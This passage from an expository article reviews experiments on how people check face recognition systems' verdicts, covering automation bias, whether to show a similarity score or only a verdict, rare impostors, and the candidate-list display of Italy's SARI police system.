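Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than it deserves. A good system's output deserves a lot of weight, so somebody who follows it may be behaving sensibly. Bartlett and McCarley give a rule for how far the criterion should move. In terms of the quantities used here, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

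where p is the chance, given the label, that the faces show the same person. The rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a "same" label is right 95% of the time, a person with a d′ of 1.4 should move their criterion all the way to −2.1.

By this standard, the volunteers relied on the labels too little. Howard and colleagues' volunteers shifted their criterion by roughly the amount that would suit labels that were right 54% of the time. The volunteers who read that the system was 95% accurate shifted theirs about as far. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, also found that people combine their own judgement with a system's very inefficiently. The rule divides by sensitivity (d′), so lower sensitivity gives a larger shift. The drop in sensitivity that came with masks would be enough to raise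 the shift from 0.21 to about 0.38, which accounts for most of the mask result.

But a reviewer who relies on the label to the ideal degree provides almost none of the check they are there to provide. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.4 sees 1,000 "same" verdicts, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
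| Copies the label | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Uses the best criterion for a 95% label | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| Judges the faces without the label | 38 | 230 | 242 |

If all errors are equally bad, the agency could do without the reviewer and save the salary. If a false match could put an innocent person in jail, the bottom row may be preferable, since a specialist could re-examine the 230 rejected matches. Under the same model, if accepting a wrong match is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should keep the criterion at 0, as if there were no label.

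The reviewer's agreement is also much weaker evidence once they have relied on the label. In this example, an independent "yes" triples the odds that the match is right, while a "yes" from the reviewer with the best criterion raises them by only 8%. The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment fell between these extremes. Their "yes" multiplied the odds by 3.7 without a label and by 2.9 after a "same" label. A detective who hears that the software and an examiner both matched the suspect could easily count one opinion twice.

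The value of p is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on the particular verdict and on how common true matches are. Three quarters of Fysh and Bindemann's "same" and "different" labels were right overall, but this included 39 of every 40 "same" labels and only 3 of every 16 "different" ones. In the police search worked through earlier, only 4.5% of the faces above the threshold were right, so a detective who trusted each hit because the software is "99% accurate" would usually be wrong. At passport gates, the unreliable verdicts are the rejections. If a gate rejects 5% of genuine travellers and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, about 98% of its rejections are false. Howard and colleagues worry that officers will get used to overruling these rejections.

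### What an independent judgement can catch

The calculation above assumes that people can recognise the software's false matches, although these are by definition look-alikes. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested this by giving 801 untrained volunteers real errors from four commercial systems, without showing them the software's verdicts. The volunteers caught most of the false matches, rejecting about 91% of those that passed only a lenient threshold and 79% of those that passed a strict one. They also rejected a third of the true matches. The test used good, passport-style photographs, and nine of every twelve pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

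Human and machine errors overlap, though. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 86 people judged some pairs of faces before seeing the verdict of a system that was right 92.5% of the time. Their initial judgements were correct on 89% of the pairs the system got right and 74% of those it got wrong. If an experiment doesn't assign verdicts to pairs at random, some of the drop in accuracy after a wrong verdict may come from those faces being harder to match.

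When a person's first answer contradicted the system, the researchers showed them the verdict and let them change their answer. Most people who had been right kept their answer, but enough switched that final answers were correct on only 62% of the pairs the system got wrong. When the verdict appeared with the faces from the start, 72% were correct. These percentages are imprecise because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, but they suggest that judging first helps little if the same person then reconsiders with the verdict in view. An agency could instead record the first answer and send any disagreement to a second examiner who hasn't seen either result.

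## Why people assisted by a system score below the system alone

Most of the label experiments used invented verdicts, many of them wrong. At a border or in a passport office, however, a person usually checks verdicts that are nearly always right, and the agency needs to know whether the checking makes the final decisions better or worse. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested this in five online experiments with 608 members of the UK public. People who saw an accurate system's verdicts did better than they had done alone, but their average score was always lower than the system's.

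### A real system with planted mistakes

The researchers ran a neural network from the University of Surrey on the 168 pairs of faces in a difficult standard test, and it got every pair right. That left no errors for a human checker to catch, so they reversed some of its verdicts. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs whose scores were closest to the threshold, where a real system would be most likely to make mistakes.

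Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown under the faces. The faces stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Control groups saw "offline" instead of an answer, and their accuracy hardly changed between the two halves, so practice doesn't explain the gains below.

| Pairs the system got wrong, out of 84 | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
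|---|---|---|---|
| 2 near the threshold | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 6 near the threshold | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 6 near the threshold, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 8 that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 8 that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The people in the first row had read that the system was right 97.6% of the time. By copying every verdict they would have gained 22 percentage points, and they gained eight. They also finished at about the same level as people whose system made four times as many mistakes. (In one further experiment, which the next section covers, the display included a similarity score.)

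Two more groups worked with a system that was right on only 54.8% of pairs. Their accuracy didn't change reliably, so they weren't following its verdicts blindly. One group knew how poor the system was, while the other had read only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people gauge a system by the mistakes they can see for themselves.

### Mistakes that people should have caught

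The fourth row of the table comes from a test that should have favoured the human checkers. Carragher and Hancock assigned the system's mistakes to pairs that more than 89% of unaided people had judged correctly in the earlier experiments, with an average of about 96%. Someone who accepted all the system's correct answers and corrected 96% of the wrong ones would have scored 99.6%, and the researchers predicted that people would beat the system.

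Participants assisted by the system scored 82.9%, nearly eight points below the system alone. Their accuracy fell when the system's verdict was wrong, even on easy pairs, though it fell further on hard ones. But accepting wrong verdicts can't be the whole problem. Participants made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the system made only eight. Even if they accepted all eight wrong verdicts, they must also have rejected about six correct ones.

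### Rejected right verdicts and accepted wrong ones

A checker's final accuracy A depends on the system's accuracy a, the share r of the system's correct verdicts that the checker rejects, and the share k of its wrong verdicts that the checker catches.

A = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)k

A checker improves on the system only if the mistakes they catch outnumber the right verdicts they reject. This requires r < k(1 − a)/a, where a is the system's accuracy, k is the share of its wrong verdicts that the checker catches, and r is the share of its right verdicts that the checker rejects. When the system is right 97.6% of the time, even a checker who catches every mistake must reject fewer than 2.5% of the right verdicts, which is at most one of the 82 in the experiment. The participants made about 14 errors on their 84 pairs. At most two of these came from accepting a wrong verdict, so the other 12 or so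 came from rejecting right ones.

People improve on a system's accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce, which gets harder as systems improve. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, even a person who catches all its mistakes will lower accuracy by rejecting more than one in a thousand of its correct verdicts. Few people could keep their error rate that low with unfamiliar faces. A volunteer who is wrong about a quarter of the time will often think two photographs of one person show different people, and can't tell from a "same" verdict alone whether it is correct.

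### A worked case with 129 people

Hua and colleagues recorded each person's answer before and after they saw the system's verdict, so the experiment shows where the errors came from. They tested 129 members of the US public on 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer on the six-point scale described earlier, saw the system's verdict next to it, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 72 pairs (92.3%), and the researchers told participants this in the instructions. As before, the researchers had assigned the system's six mistakes to the pairs closest to the threshold.

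Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's verdict, still 13 points below the system alone. Almost every change of answer was towards that verdict, with 1,513 such changes when the system was right and 138 when it was wrong. The published totals also allow a rough count of a typical participant's answers. The percentage falls in accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong, given below, imply that about 45% of first answers on those pairs were right, and the rest of the count follows by subtraction.

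| What the typical participant did | 72 right verdicts | 6 wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Had already given the same answer as the system | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Had disagreed, and switched | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Had disagreed, and didn't switch | 12.0 | 1.6 |

The system made six errors, and the typical participant finished with about 16. In twelve of those, the participant rejected a right verdict. In another 3.3, the participant had already made the same mistake as the system. Only about one error in 16 came from a wrong verdict changing a right answer, which is the usual worry about automation bias. The participant correctly rejected 1.6 of the system's six wrong verdicts.

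These proportions depend on how rarely the system was wrong. A less accurate system would have misled people more often. The count also gives all errors equal weight, though a police force might consider some worse than others. Even so, an agency that responds to these results by warning its staff not to trust the system could lower their average accuracy.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

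A good checker would accept the system's correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. The participants seemed at first not to distinguish between the two at all. Hua and colleagues report how often people switched to the system's answer, broken down by how confident they had been in their own.

| First answer | Switched after a right verdict | Switched after a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 33% |
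| "Probably" | 16% | 15% |
| "Definitely" | 7% | 7% |

However, these percentages are shares of all answers at each level of confidence, including answers that already agreed with the system and so could not switch to its verdict. Agreement was more common when the verdict was right. Counting only the disagreements in the earlier table, people switched to the system's verdict about 49% of the time when it was right (11.7 of 23.7) and about 40% of the time when it was wrong (1.1 of 2.7). So they were slightly better at resisting bad advice than good advice. But that nine-point difference comes from only six pairs of faces, and another six might give a different result.

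People's confidence in their first answer affected whether they switched more than the quality of the advice did. When the system correctly contradicted them, people who had been guessing switched 64% to 73% of the time, and people who had answered "definitely" switched 24% to 31% of the time. (The exact figures depend on how many first answers at each confidence level were right in the cases the system got wrong.) It is sensible to switch more readily when unsure, and "definitely" answers were right more often than guesses, 74% against 57%. But people who answered "definitely" were far too confident. When their answer clashed with the system's, the system was right at least four times out of five.

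After seeing the verdicts, people also became more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 34% to 44%, and 87% of the final "definitely" answers were right, up from 74%. Even these answers were less reliable than the system's verdicts were on average.

### Less time to look

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Fall in accuracy on the system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
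| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31% |

The last column gives relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 25% right would count as 50%. The system helped people most when they had only two seconds to look. It brought all three conditions to within about two points of each other, which is useful for an airport with long queues.

People also switched more often after a two-second view, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. Most of the extra switching seems to come from worse first answers, and only a little, if any, from greater deference, although the paper's title describes it as greater dependence on the machine. People who have less time make more mistakes and so disagree more often with an accurate system, which, as Hua and colleagues point out, gave them more opportunities to switch. By the same rough count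 as before, they switched in about half of the disagreements at every viewing time.

It's unclear whether hurried people are also easier to mislead. The drops in the last column are larger at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment included only two system mistakes per viewing time, so it could have missed a substantial effect. An earlier version by the same researchers, using an easier set of faces, showed a similar overall pattern but no significant effect of time pressure.

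### People behaved as if they were tossing a coin

If people defer to a system in half of their disagreements with it, their final accuracy should be halfway between their own and the system's. In Hua and colleagues' study, people alone scored 65.3% and the system scored 92.3%, so the halfway point is 78.8%. Participants assisted by the system scored 78.9%. In the five comparisons in the first table, assisted people scored between zero and three percentage points below the halfway point.

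Bartlett and McCarley call this the coin-flip model. If the person and the aid agree, that is the answer, and if they disagree, chance decides. It is one of seven models that they compared with people's performance on a different task, judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots with the help of an aid that was right 93% of the time. Other models use the aid better. Under the "best decides" model, whoever is more accurate on average makes every decision. Under probability matching, a person defers to the aid as often as the aid is right, so a 93% aid wins 93% of disagreements. Under optimal weighting, the aid reveals how strong its evidence is and the person gives each source the weight its accuracy deserves. If their errors are independent, the resulting sensitivity is

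d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

The second row of the first table shows roughly how far apart the models are. The participants in that row averaged a d′ of 1.70 alone, and the system had 2.93.

| Rule for combining the two judgements | Expected d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.4 |
| Best decides | 2.9 |
| Probability matching | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.2 |
| What the participants achieved | 2.3 |

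These are rough calculations from group averages. Nobody in that experiment could have reached 3.4, because the display gave only verdicts, but participants could have reached 2.9 without looking at the faces.

Bartlett and colleagues found the same shortfall in a more careful analysis of all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, using a statistical model that estimates each person's sensitivity. Aided performance was closest to that of the least efficient strategies they considered. Because this is a reanalysis, it isn't a second demonstration of the shortfall, but it shows that the shortfall is about as large as the one Bartlett and McCarley found with coloured dots. In that task, people's results also came closest to the two least efficient models, so the problem is probably not specific to faces.

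The coin-flip model describes the size of the loss but not how people decide. People who were guessing deferred to the system far more often than people who felt certain, whereas a coin flip would not depend on confidence. The model also fails when the system is bad. Flipping a coin to choose between their own answer and that of the 54.8% system would have lowered people's accuracy to about 65%, but it stayed at around 75%. People seem to discount an obviously poor system but never give a very good one enough weight.

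### Some people do beat the system

Individuals differ widely in how well they score with a system's help. In the study of trust in automation mentioned in the previous section, 160 members of the US public judged an easier set of faces with help from a system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs (95%). The average participant improved from 82.2% to 91.3%, again below the system's score. But 37 people scored above 95%, including 15 who got every pair right, and another 37 scored exactly 95%.

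People could get the same score in very different ways. Of those who scored exactly 95%, eight had copied every one of the system's verdicts, while another eight had caught both of its mistakes but wrongly overruled two of its correct answers. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy couldn't tell these groups apart, although the first provided no check on the system.

Before the aided half, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them, and 130 said yes. Their median gain was 10 points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said no. They were also more likely to accept the system's mistakes. Of the two pairs the system got wrong, they judged an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for people who didn't trust it. Without verdicts, both groups had judged about 1.56 of two equivalent pairs correctly. Trust helped overall because 38 of the system's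 40 verdicts were right. The researchers couldn't assign trust at random, so something else about the people who trusted the system may explain part of the difference.

Participants also seem to have expected the shortfall. They knew that the system was right 95% of the time, yet on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system alone. The study doesn't explain why so many people expected, in effect, to overrule a more accurate system. Perhaps they thought that copying its answers would defeat the purpose of the exercise. The instructions in Carragher and Hancock's experiments told people to give their own decision and correct the system where they thought it was wrong, so some participants may have looked for mistakes to correct.

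The people who matched or beat the system were also somewhat better at the task without it, scoring 85.7% alone compared with 79.2% for the rest. People who trusted automation more also tended to score higher with the system's help. An agency might therefore benefit from selecting staff who are good at the task and willing to accept help. But with only two mistakes to catch, luck could easily decide whether someone scored 95% or 100%, and nobody retested the top scorers.

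### Whether examiners would do better

All of these participants were volunteers recruited online for a small payment, with no training, no colleagues to consult and no consequences for mistakes. A facial examiner has a much better chance of outperforming a system. The passport tests showed that examiners are especially good at telling similar faces apart, and they can also answer "inconclusive". A volunteer who has to choose between "same" and "different" will sometimes reject the system's correct answer on little more than a hunch.

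A specialist can only improve accuracy where the system makes mistakes. Suppose an examiner catches 90% of the system's wrong verdicts and rejects just 2% of its right ones, far better than any group of volunteers did.

| System's accuracy on the cases it sends to the examiner | Accuracy after the examiner's review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 96.4% |
| 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% |

The same examiner makes a weak system much more accurate and an excellent one slightly less accurate. If these invented rates are roughly right, an agency should reserve its best examiners for images on which the system is unreliable. Having them review every passport portrait would waste their time, at least as far as accuracy goes. A real examiner would also find the difficult images harder, so the gain in the first row is probably too large.

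How hard it is for people to catch a system's errors depends on whether both struggle with the same faces. Carragher and Hancock compared a real network's scores with the accuracy of 383 unaided people. For same-person pairs the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to miss the pairs that the network scored low. For different-person pairs it was only −0.27, so high-scoring look-alikes were only a little harder for people than other strangers. A human check may therefore help more against false matches than against misses. That is encouraging for police work, but it comes from one network and one set of fairly clear photographs, on which the network made no mistakes.

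Judging pairs of photographs accurately is also only part of the job. Officers at passport gates deal with travellers the gates can't process, and they can ask a traveller questions or request a second document. Detectives can check the case file. Someone also has to explain the decision and answer for it if it's wrong. European border guidelines require human oversight of automatic gates, as Kokje and colleagues note. Volunteers' scores in experiments don't justify dropping that requirement, though they are a reason not to assume that a person will correct the system's mistakes just by looking at the same two pictures.

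Nobody has yet shown that working professionals avoid the shortfall in one-to-one comparisons. In 2022, Carragher and Hancock called for a test with border officers, and in 2025 Hua and colleagues called for one with people who have professional experience. Edakoth and colleagues, who ran the largest of the 2026 experiments described in the previous section, also used untrained volunteers. They found that similarly accurate systems can differ a great deal in how easily people catch their mistakes, possibly because only some systems rely on the same facial features as people do. Agencies mostly choose systems by accuracy alone, and the standard tests don't measure how a person and a system perform together. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies that need human review should also choose a system by how many of its errors reviewers can catch.

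## Showing a similarity score or only a verdict

The volunteers in the previous section couldn't tell a reliable verdict from a doubtful one, because the system showed "same" whether the similarity score was high or borderline. A system could show the score instead of the verdict, or show both. In principle, examiners could then use the score to decide which verdicts to doubt. In experiments, people do pay attention to the score, but it has made them only slightly more accurate, if at all, and it hasn't reliably helped them catch the system's mistakes.

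### Two pairs with the same verdict

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system reports a match at scores of 0.50 and above. It scores pair A at 0.52 and pair B at 0.83, so an examiner who sees only verdicts sees "match" for both. The agency has also followed up its earlier matches and knows which were right.

| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | "Match" verdicts that were right |
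|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1,999 | 1 | 99.95% |
| All scores of 0.50 or above | 8,970 | 30 | 99.7% |

An examiner who sees only the verdict "match" has to treat both pairs as 99.7% likely to be correct. With the score, the examiner can see that pair A belongs to a group in which one match in four is wrong. Slightly different lighting might have pushed pair A below the threshold, while pair B scored well above it.

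Under the rule given earlier, the best criterion for an examiner with a d′ of 1.4 is about −0.8 for pairs like A and −5.4 for pairs like B. Using the first criterion on the 80 pairs in the top row, the examiner would catch about 9 of the 20 wrong matches and reject about 4 of the 60 right ones. An examiner who relied on the 99.7% figure would accept almost every pair. The real gain from seeing the score would probably be smaller, since borderline pairs tend to be harder for people too. The score also doesn't protect against mistakes far from the threshold, such as a match between identical twins.

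### A system that made no mistakes

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues compared the two displays in conditions closer to a real passport check. They collected 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix followed London's 2021 census, and only 16 pairs showed different people. A research system from Imperial College London judged all 160 correctly, and the researchers added no errors to its judgements. They told participants, Londoners recruited online, that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces.

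Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale without help, then rated it again with the system's output on the screen. One group of 54 saw a score from 0 to 1 and knew the threshold was 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both groups improved by about the same amount. The researchers measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For sensitivity, it was 0.60 for having the system's help and 0.00 for the type of display. Nobody in either group got every pair right, though anyone could have done so by copying the system.

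The displays did differ in their effect on the criterion. People who saw only verdicts leaned further towards "match" (partial eta squared 0.08), even in their unaided first ratings. This lean appeared within the first 40 pairs and then stayed level, whereas people who saw scores drifted more slowly. Mueller and colleagues think that people came to expect matches after a long run of "match" verdicts, and that scores weakened this expectation by showing that some of the matches were close calls.

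The researchers tested the two groups one after the other and didn't assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A third group of 111 people judged the same faces without any system. They leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did, while the score group leaned less (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). So the verdicts may not have biased anyone. People may have leaned towards "match" because mismatches were rare, and the scores may have reduced that lean.

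Scores also changed how confident people became. The researchers divided each change in rating by the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 4 to 5 on a scale ending at 6 counted as 0.5. Among people who saw scores, this measure rose with the score (correlations of 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for different-person pairs). They changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and little when it was close. Among people who saw only verdicts, the correlations were near zero (−0.11 and 0.06), so a borderline match raised their confidence as much as a clear one.

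Mueller and colleagues call this overconfidence and recommend that users always see the score. But every verdict in their test was right, so the extra confidence was never misplaced, and users who were cautious about borderline pairs had no wrong verdicts to catch. Researchers need to test a system that makes mistakes to find out whether seeing the score helps people catch them.

### When some verdicts are wrong

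In one of Carragher and Hancock's five experiments, 48 people saw a score and a verdict together, for example "0.75 (same)", and the instructions gave the threshold as 0.50. The system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, with scores of 0.45 and 0.55. No correct verdict had a score that close to the threshold. Someone who judged those two pairs by eye and copied the verdict on the rest would have scored at least 97.6%.

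Participants who saw similarity scores were 86.6% accurate, up from 76.2% without help. Those who saw only verdicts, in the matching experiment, had gained eight points, and the two gains did not differ significantly. Participants who saw scores made about 11 errors each, at least nine of them by overruling correct verdicts, even though most of the correct scores were far from the threshold.

The third experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* used a system's real mistakes. Seventy-five people in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces. They saw only the system's verdict for half of the pairs, and the verdict with a similarity percentage for the other half. Six verdicts in each half were wrong.

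People were 1.13 percentage points more accurate overall when they saw the percentage than when they saw only the verdict. The gain came from pairs the system got right, where the odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong answer) were 1.36 times as high with the percentage. On pairs the system got wrong, the odds were about 0.73 times as high. There were so few of these pairs that the drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the percentage helped on them. The wrong verdicts mostly had scores near the cut-off, as the theory predicts, but people still didn't treat those scores as a warning that the verdict might be wrong.

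In a later experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 77 people decide when to see the percentage. Participants asked for it on 12% of the pairs the system got right and 20% of those it got wrong, so they seem to have had some sense of which verdicts were doubtful. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the percentage was always shown. People who asked for it were less likely to follow the verdict, which made them less accurate when the verdict was right. They had probably asked because they already disagreed with the verdict, and the percentage alone gave them no reason to change their minds.

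### What people make of the number

The percentages in the German experiment may have been hard to interpret. The software calculated a distance between the faces from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted it from 1 to get a similarity. The system reported a match when the distance was 0.40 or less, so the cut-off was a displayed similarity of 60%. A pair could therefore appear as "58%" beside the word "mismatch". Anyone who read the number as a probability would see a 58% chance of a match and think the system had contradicted itself. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants where the cut-off was. Kokje and colleagues did explain it in the later experiment, but the percentage still brought no overall benefit.

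Mueller and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by moving the threshold to the middle of the scale. Their system's raw scores ran from −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. They stretched the part below the threshold to fill the range from 0 to 0.5 and squeezed the part above it into the range from 0.5 to 1:

displayed score = 0.5 × (raw + 0.1)/0.4 below the threshold

displayed score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (raw − 0.3)/0.7 at or above it

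A raw score of 0.34 becomes 0.53, which shows how close it is to the new threshold of 0.5. But the scale is now different above and below the threshold. A raw score 0.08 above the threshold appears as 0.56, and one 0.08 below it appears as 0.40, so the non-match looks much safer than the match. A threshold of 0.5 also makes the score look even more like a probability. Mueller and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the new scale better than the old one.

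People may also discount a score because it doesn't fit what they see. When Mueller and colleagues' third group rated how alike the faces looked, their ratings correlated at only 0.54 with the system's scores for same-person pairs. A high score for two faces that look different could seem like a malfunction. Scores can also change what people see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, randomly assigned scores changed how alike the candidates looked to participants.

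### Why the two papers disagree about confidence

Scores limited people's confidence on borderline pairs in London, but in Germany, adding a percentage made people more certain overall, multiplying the odds of a more certain answer by 1.17. The experiments differed in several ways that could have affected these results.

| | London experiments | German experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Score or verdict | Verdict with or without a score |
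| Who saw them | Separate groups | The same people |
| Wrong verdicts | None | 12 of 160 |
| Accuracy people read beforehand | Over 99.9% | None given |
| Measure of confidence | Whether it changed with the score | How high it was overall |

The last row removes much of the conflict, because confidence can rise on average and still rise less for borderline pairs. In the German experiment, too, people's ratings moved towards "definite match" as the percentage rose, as long as the verdict was right. The ratings didn't move this way when the verdict was wrong, but the scores in those cases were so close together that a pattern would have been hard to see.

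*Understanding the influence* offers another explanation: people weigh the evidence when they see only a score, but a score beside a verdict makes the verdict look better supported. This is plausible, but neither paper compared all three displays. If the explanation is right, an agency that adds a percentage to its existing "match" message could make its staff more confident without helping them catch more mistakes.

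It may be better to use the score before the examiner sees the pair. An agency could send borderline cases to a specialist, or to two people working separately, without showing anyone the number. *Understanding the influence* suggests something similar, with people deciding only the cases where the system's confidence is low. Examiners wouldn't have to interpret the scale, but somebody would still have to work out which scores count as borderline for the agency's own photographs.

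### Telling people how accurate the system is

An agency could also tell its staff how often the system is right. In the first experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 94 people, nearly all in Germany, judged four sets of 48 pairs. They judged one set without help and the other three with a system described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. It was the same system each time, and it was right about 93% of the time.

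| What people read | Odds of a correct answer, compared with no help | Estimated accuracy on a typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1 | 92.2% |
| 95% accurate | 1.34 | 94.0% |
| 70% accurate | 1.19 | 93.3% |
| Accuracy unknown | 1.36 | 94.1% |

The three descriptions produced no reliable differences in accuracy. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the "70%" system was not reliably better than no help. None of the descriptions could have helped much, because the photographs in each pair were taken minutes apart and 30 of the 94 people were more accurate than the system without seeing its verdicts. Carragher and Hancock used faces that were much harder to match, and they also found no reliable difference between people who knew the system's accuracy and people who didn't. This may not be surprising, because people can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which verdicts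 to doubt.

### Why people miss rare impostors

Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. The evidence favours a change of criterion, in which people become more willing to call a pair a match, over the possibility that they stop looking too early because they expect one. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reviews attempts to fix the problem by giving people time to reconsider, warning them about errors or showing them bursts of mismatches, and none of these worked for faces.

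Such a change reduces total errors. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.4 might judge 160 pairs, 16 of them impostors.

| Criterion | Impostors accepted | Genuine pairs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lean) | 4 | 35 | 39 |
| −1.57 (fewest errors) | 13 | 2 | 15 |

This person leans towards "match", which avoids more than half of the errors but lets in 13 of the 16 impostors. A border agency would probably prefer the top row, or something between the two, because a false rejection delays a traveller by a few minutes, while a false acceptance could let a criminal through.

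Working screeners show the same pattern. Weatherford and colleagues tested 24 people with at least a year's experience of checking ID cards and 54 without it. Both groups accepted more impostors when impostors were rare, and rejected more genuine holders when genuine holders were rare. The experiment had only about eight professionals at each level of rarity, so it could have missed a modest benefit of experience.

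People may not need to know how rare impostors are for this to happen. In the second experiment in *Understanding the influence*, 78 people judged sets of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, without being told the proportion. They were more inclined to answer "match" in both sets with few mismatches. Overall accuracy didn't change reliably, but this is weak evidence that rarity does no harm, since the 10% set contained four mismatches and the 5% set only two. The estimated extra loss of accuracy on mismatches in the 10% set was large (an odds ratio of 0.26) but narrowly missed statistical significance. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (2021) reports that 452 people of ordinary ability were more accurate when one kind of pair was rare, probably because nobody had told them about the imbalance. Knowing the rate may therefore strengthen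 the effect. Feedback could too, since it made the effect worse in an earlier experiment by Weatherford and colleagues.

A good system reduces people's errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the London experiments, the system identified all 16 mismatches, and people became more accurate once they saw its output. They still did worse on mismatches than on matches because they sometimes overruled correct warnings.

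An impostor is more dangerous when the system accepts them too, because the examiner, who already expects a match, then sees a "match" verdict. The London experiments included no such case, and the German sets with few mismatches had one each. The closest evidence comes from Fysh and Bindemann's students, who also saw few mismatches and most often missed those wrongly labelled "same".

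## Percentages and ranking on candidate lists, tested on the layout of Italy's police system

An officer checking a passport sees one pair of faces and at most one score. A police search produces a list of faces, often with a score beside each one and the highest score at the top, so the reviewer has both the score and the position in the list as hints about whom to choose. The Italian police use a system like this, and psychologists in Rome have tested a copy of its display on volunteers.

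### Fifty faces from a gallery of ten million

The system is SARI Enterprise, short for *Sistema Automatico di Riconoscimento Immagini* (automatic image recognition system). Italian police have used it on a large scale since 2018. An officer uploads a probe image, typically from a security camera, and the software searches the portraits in AFIS, the national fingerprint database. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, report that this gallery holds more than 10 million images. Lorenzo Rinaldi, a forensic police official interviewed in Poliziamoderna's *Mettiamoci la faccia*, says it covers more than 10 million different people. Some are in it because the police investigated them, others because they applied for asylum or a residence permit. It does not include passport or identity card photographs.

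Every SARI search returns 50 faces in order of similarity, each with a percentage, even if the right person is not in the gallery. The system never labels a face as a match. The officer views four or eight faces at a time, can click on any face to see it beside the probe image, and must go through all 50 before deciding. Rinaldi says that operators naturally start with the highest scores but rely on their training to compare the faces, and that the result is only an investigative lead.

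Italian sources don't agree on what to call the percentage. Rinaldi describes it as a measure of similarity, and Poliziamoderna's *Un volto nella folla*, a report on the system's public presentation, calls it a percentage of "matching". Carrer (2025), in *SARI Schedatura del Dipartimento di Pubblica Sicurezza e Riconoscimento Facciale*, calls it a percentage of accuracy, which wrongly suggests that it is the chance that the face is the right one. Blitz Quotidiano's *Come funziona il cervellone che ha scovato l'aggressore di Termini* warns that even a candidate at 95% can be the wrong person. Some police officers are told to ignore the percentages, according to Naser and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people can do that.

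### Three layouts and three treatments of the percentage

The researchers divided 180 untrained people, with an average age of 24, into nine groups of 20. Each person studied a target face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They did this ten times, with different faces each time, and five of the ten lists contained the target. Participants could click on a face to compare it with the target side by side, and had up to three and a half minutes per list.

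Some groups saw one face at a time on a screen, some saw four, and some saw a larger "simultaneous" layout. The simultaneous layout had eight faces according to the paper's summary, but six according to its description of the procedure. Within each layout, one group saw no percentages, one saw them, and one saw them but was told to ignore them.

People with the simultaneous layout gave the right answer on 67% of lists, compared with 56% for four faces at a time and 57% for one at a time. A right answer meant picking the target or, on a list without the target, picking nobody. The clearest differences were on the lists without the target, where people chose an innocent face 28% of the time with the simultaneous layout and about 40% with the others. Showing percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

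| Faces per screen | No percentages | Percentages shown | Shown, with instruction to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or eight | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One | 24% | 44% | 52% |

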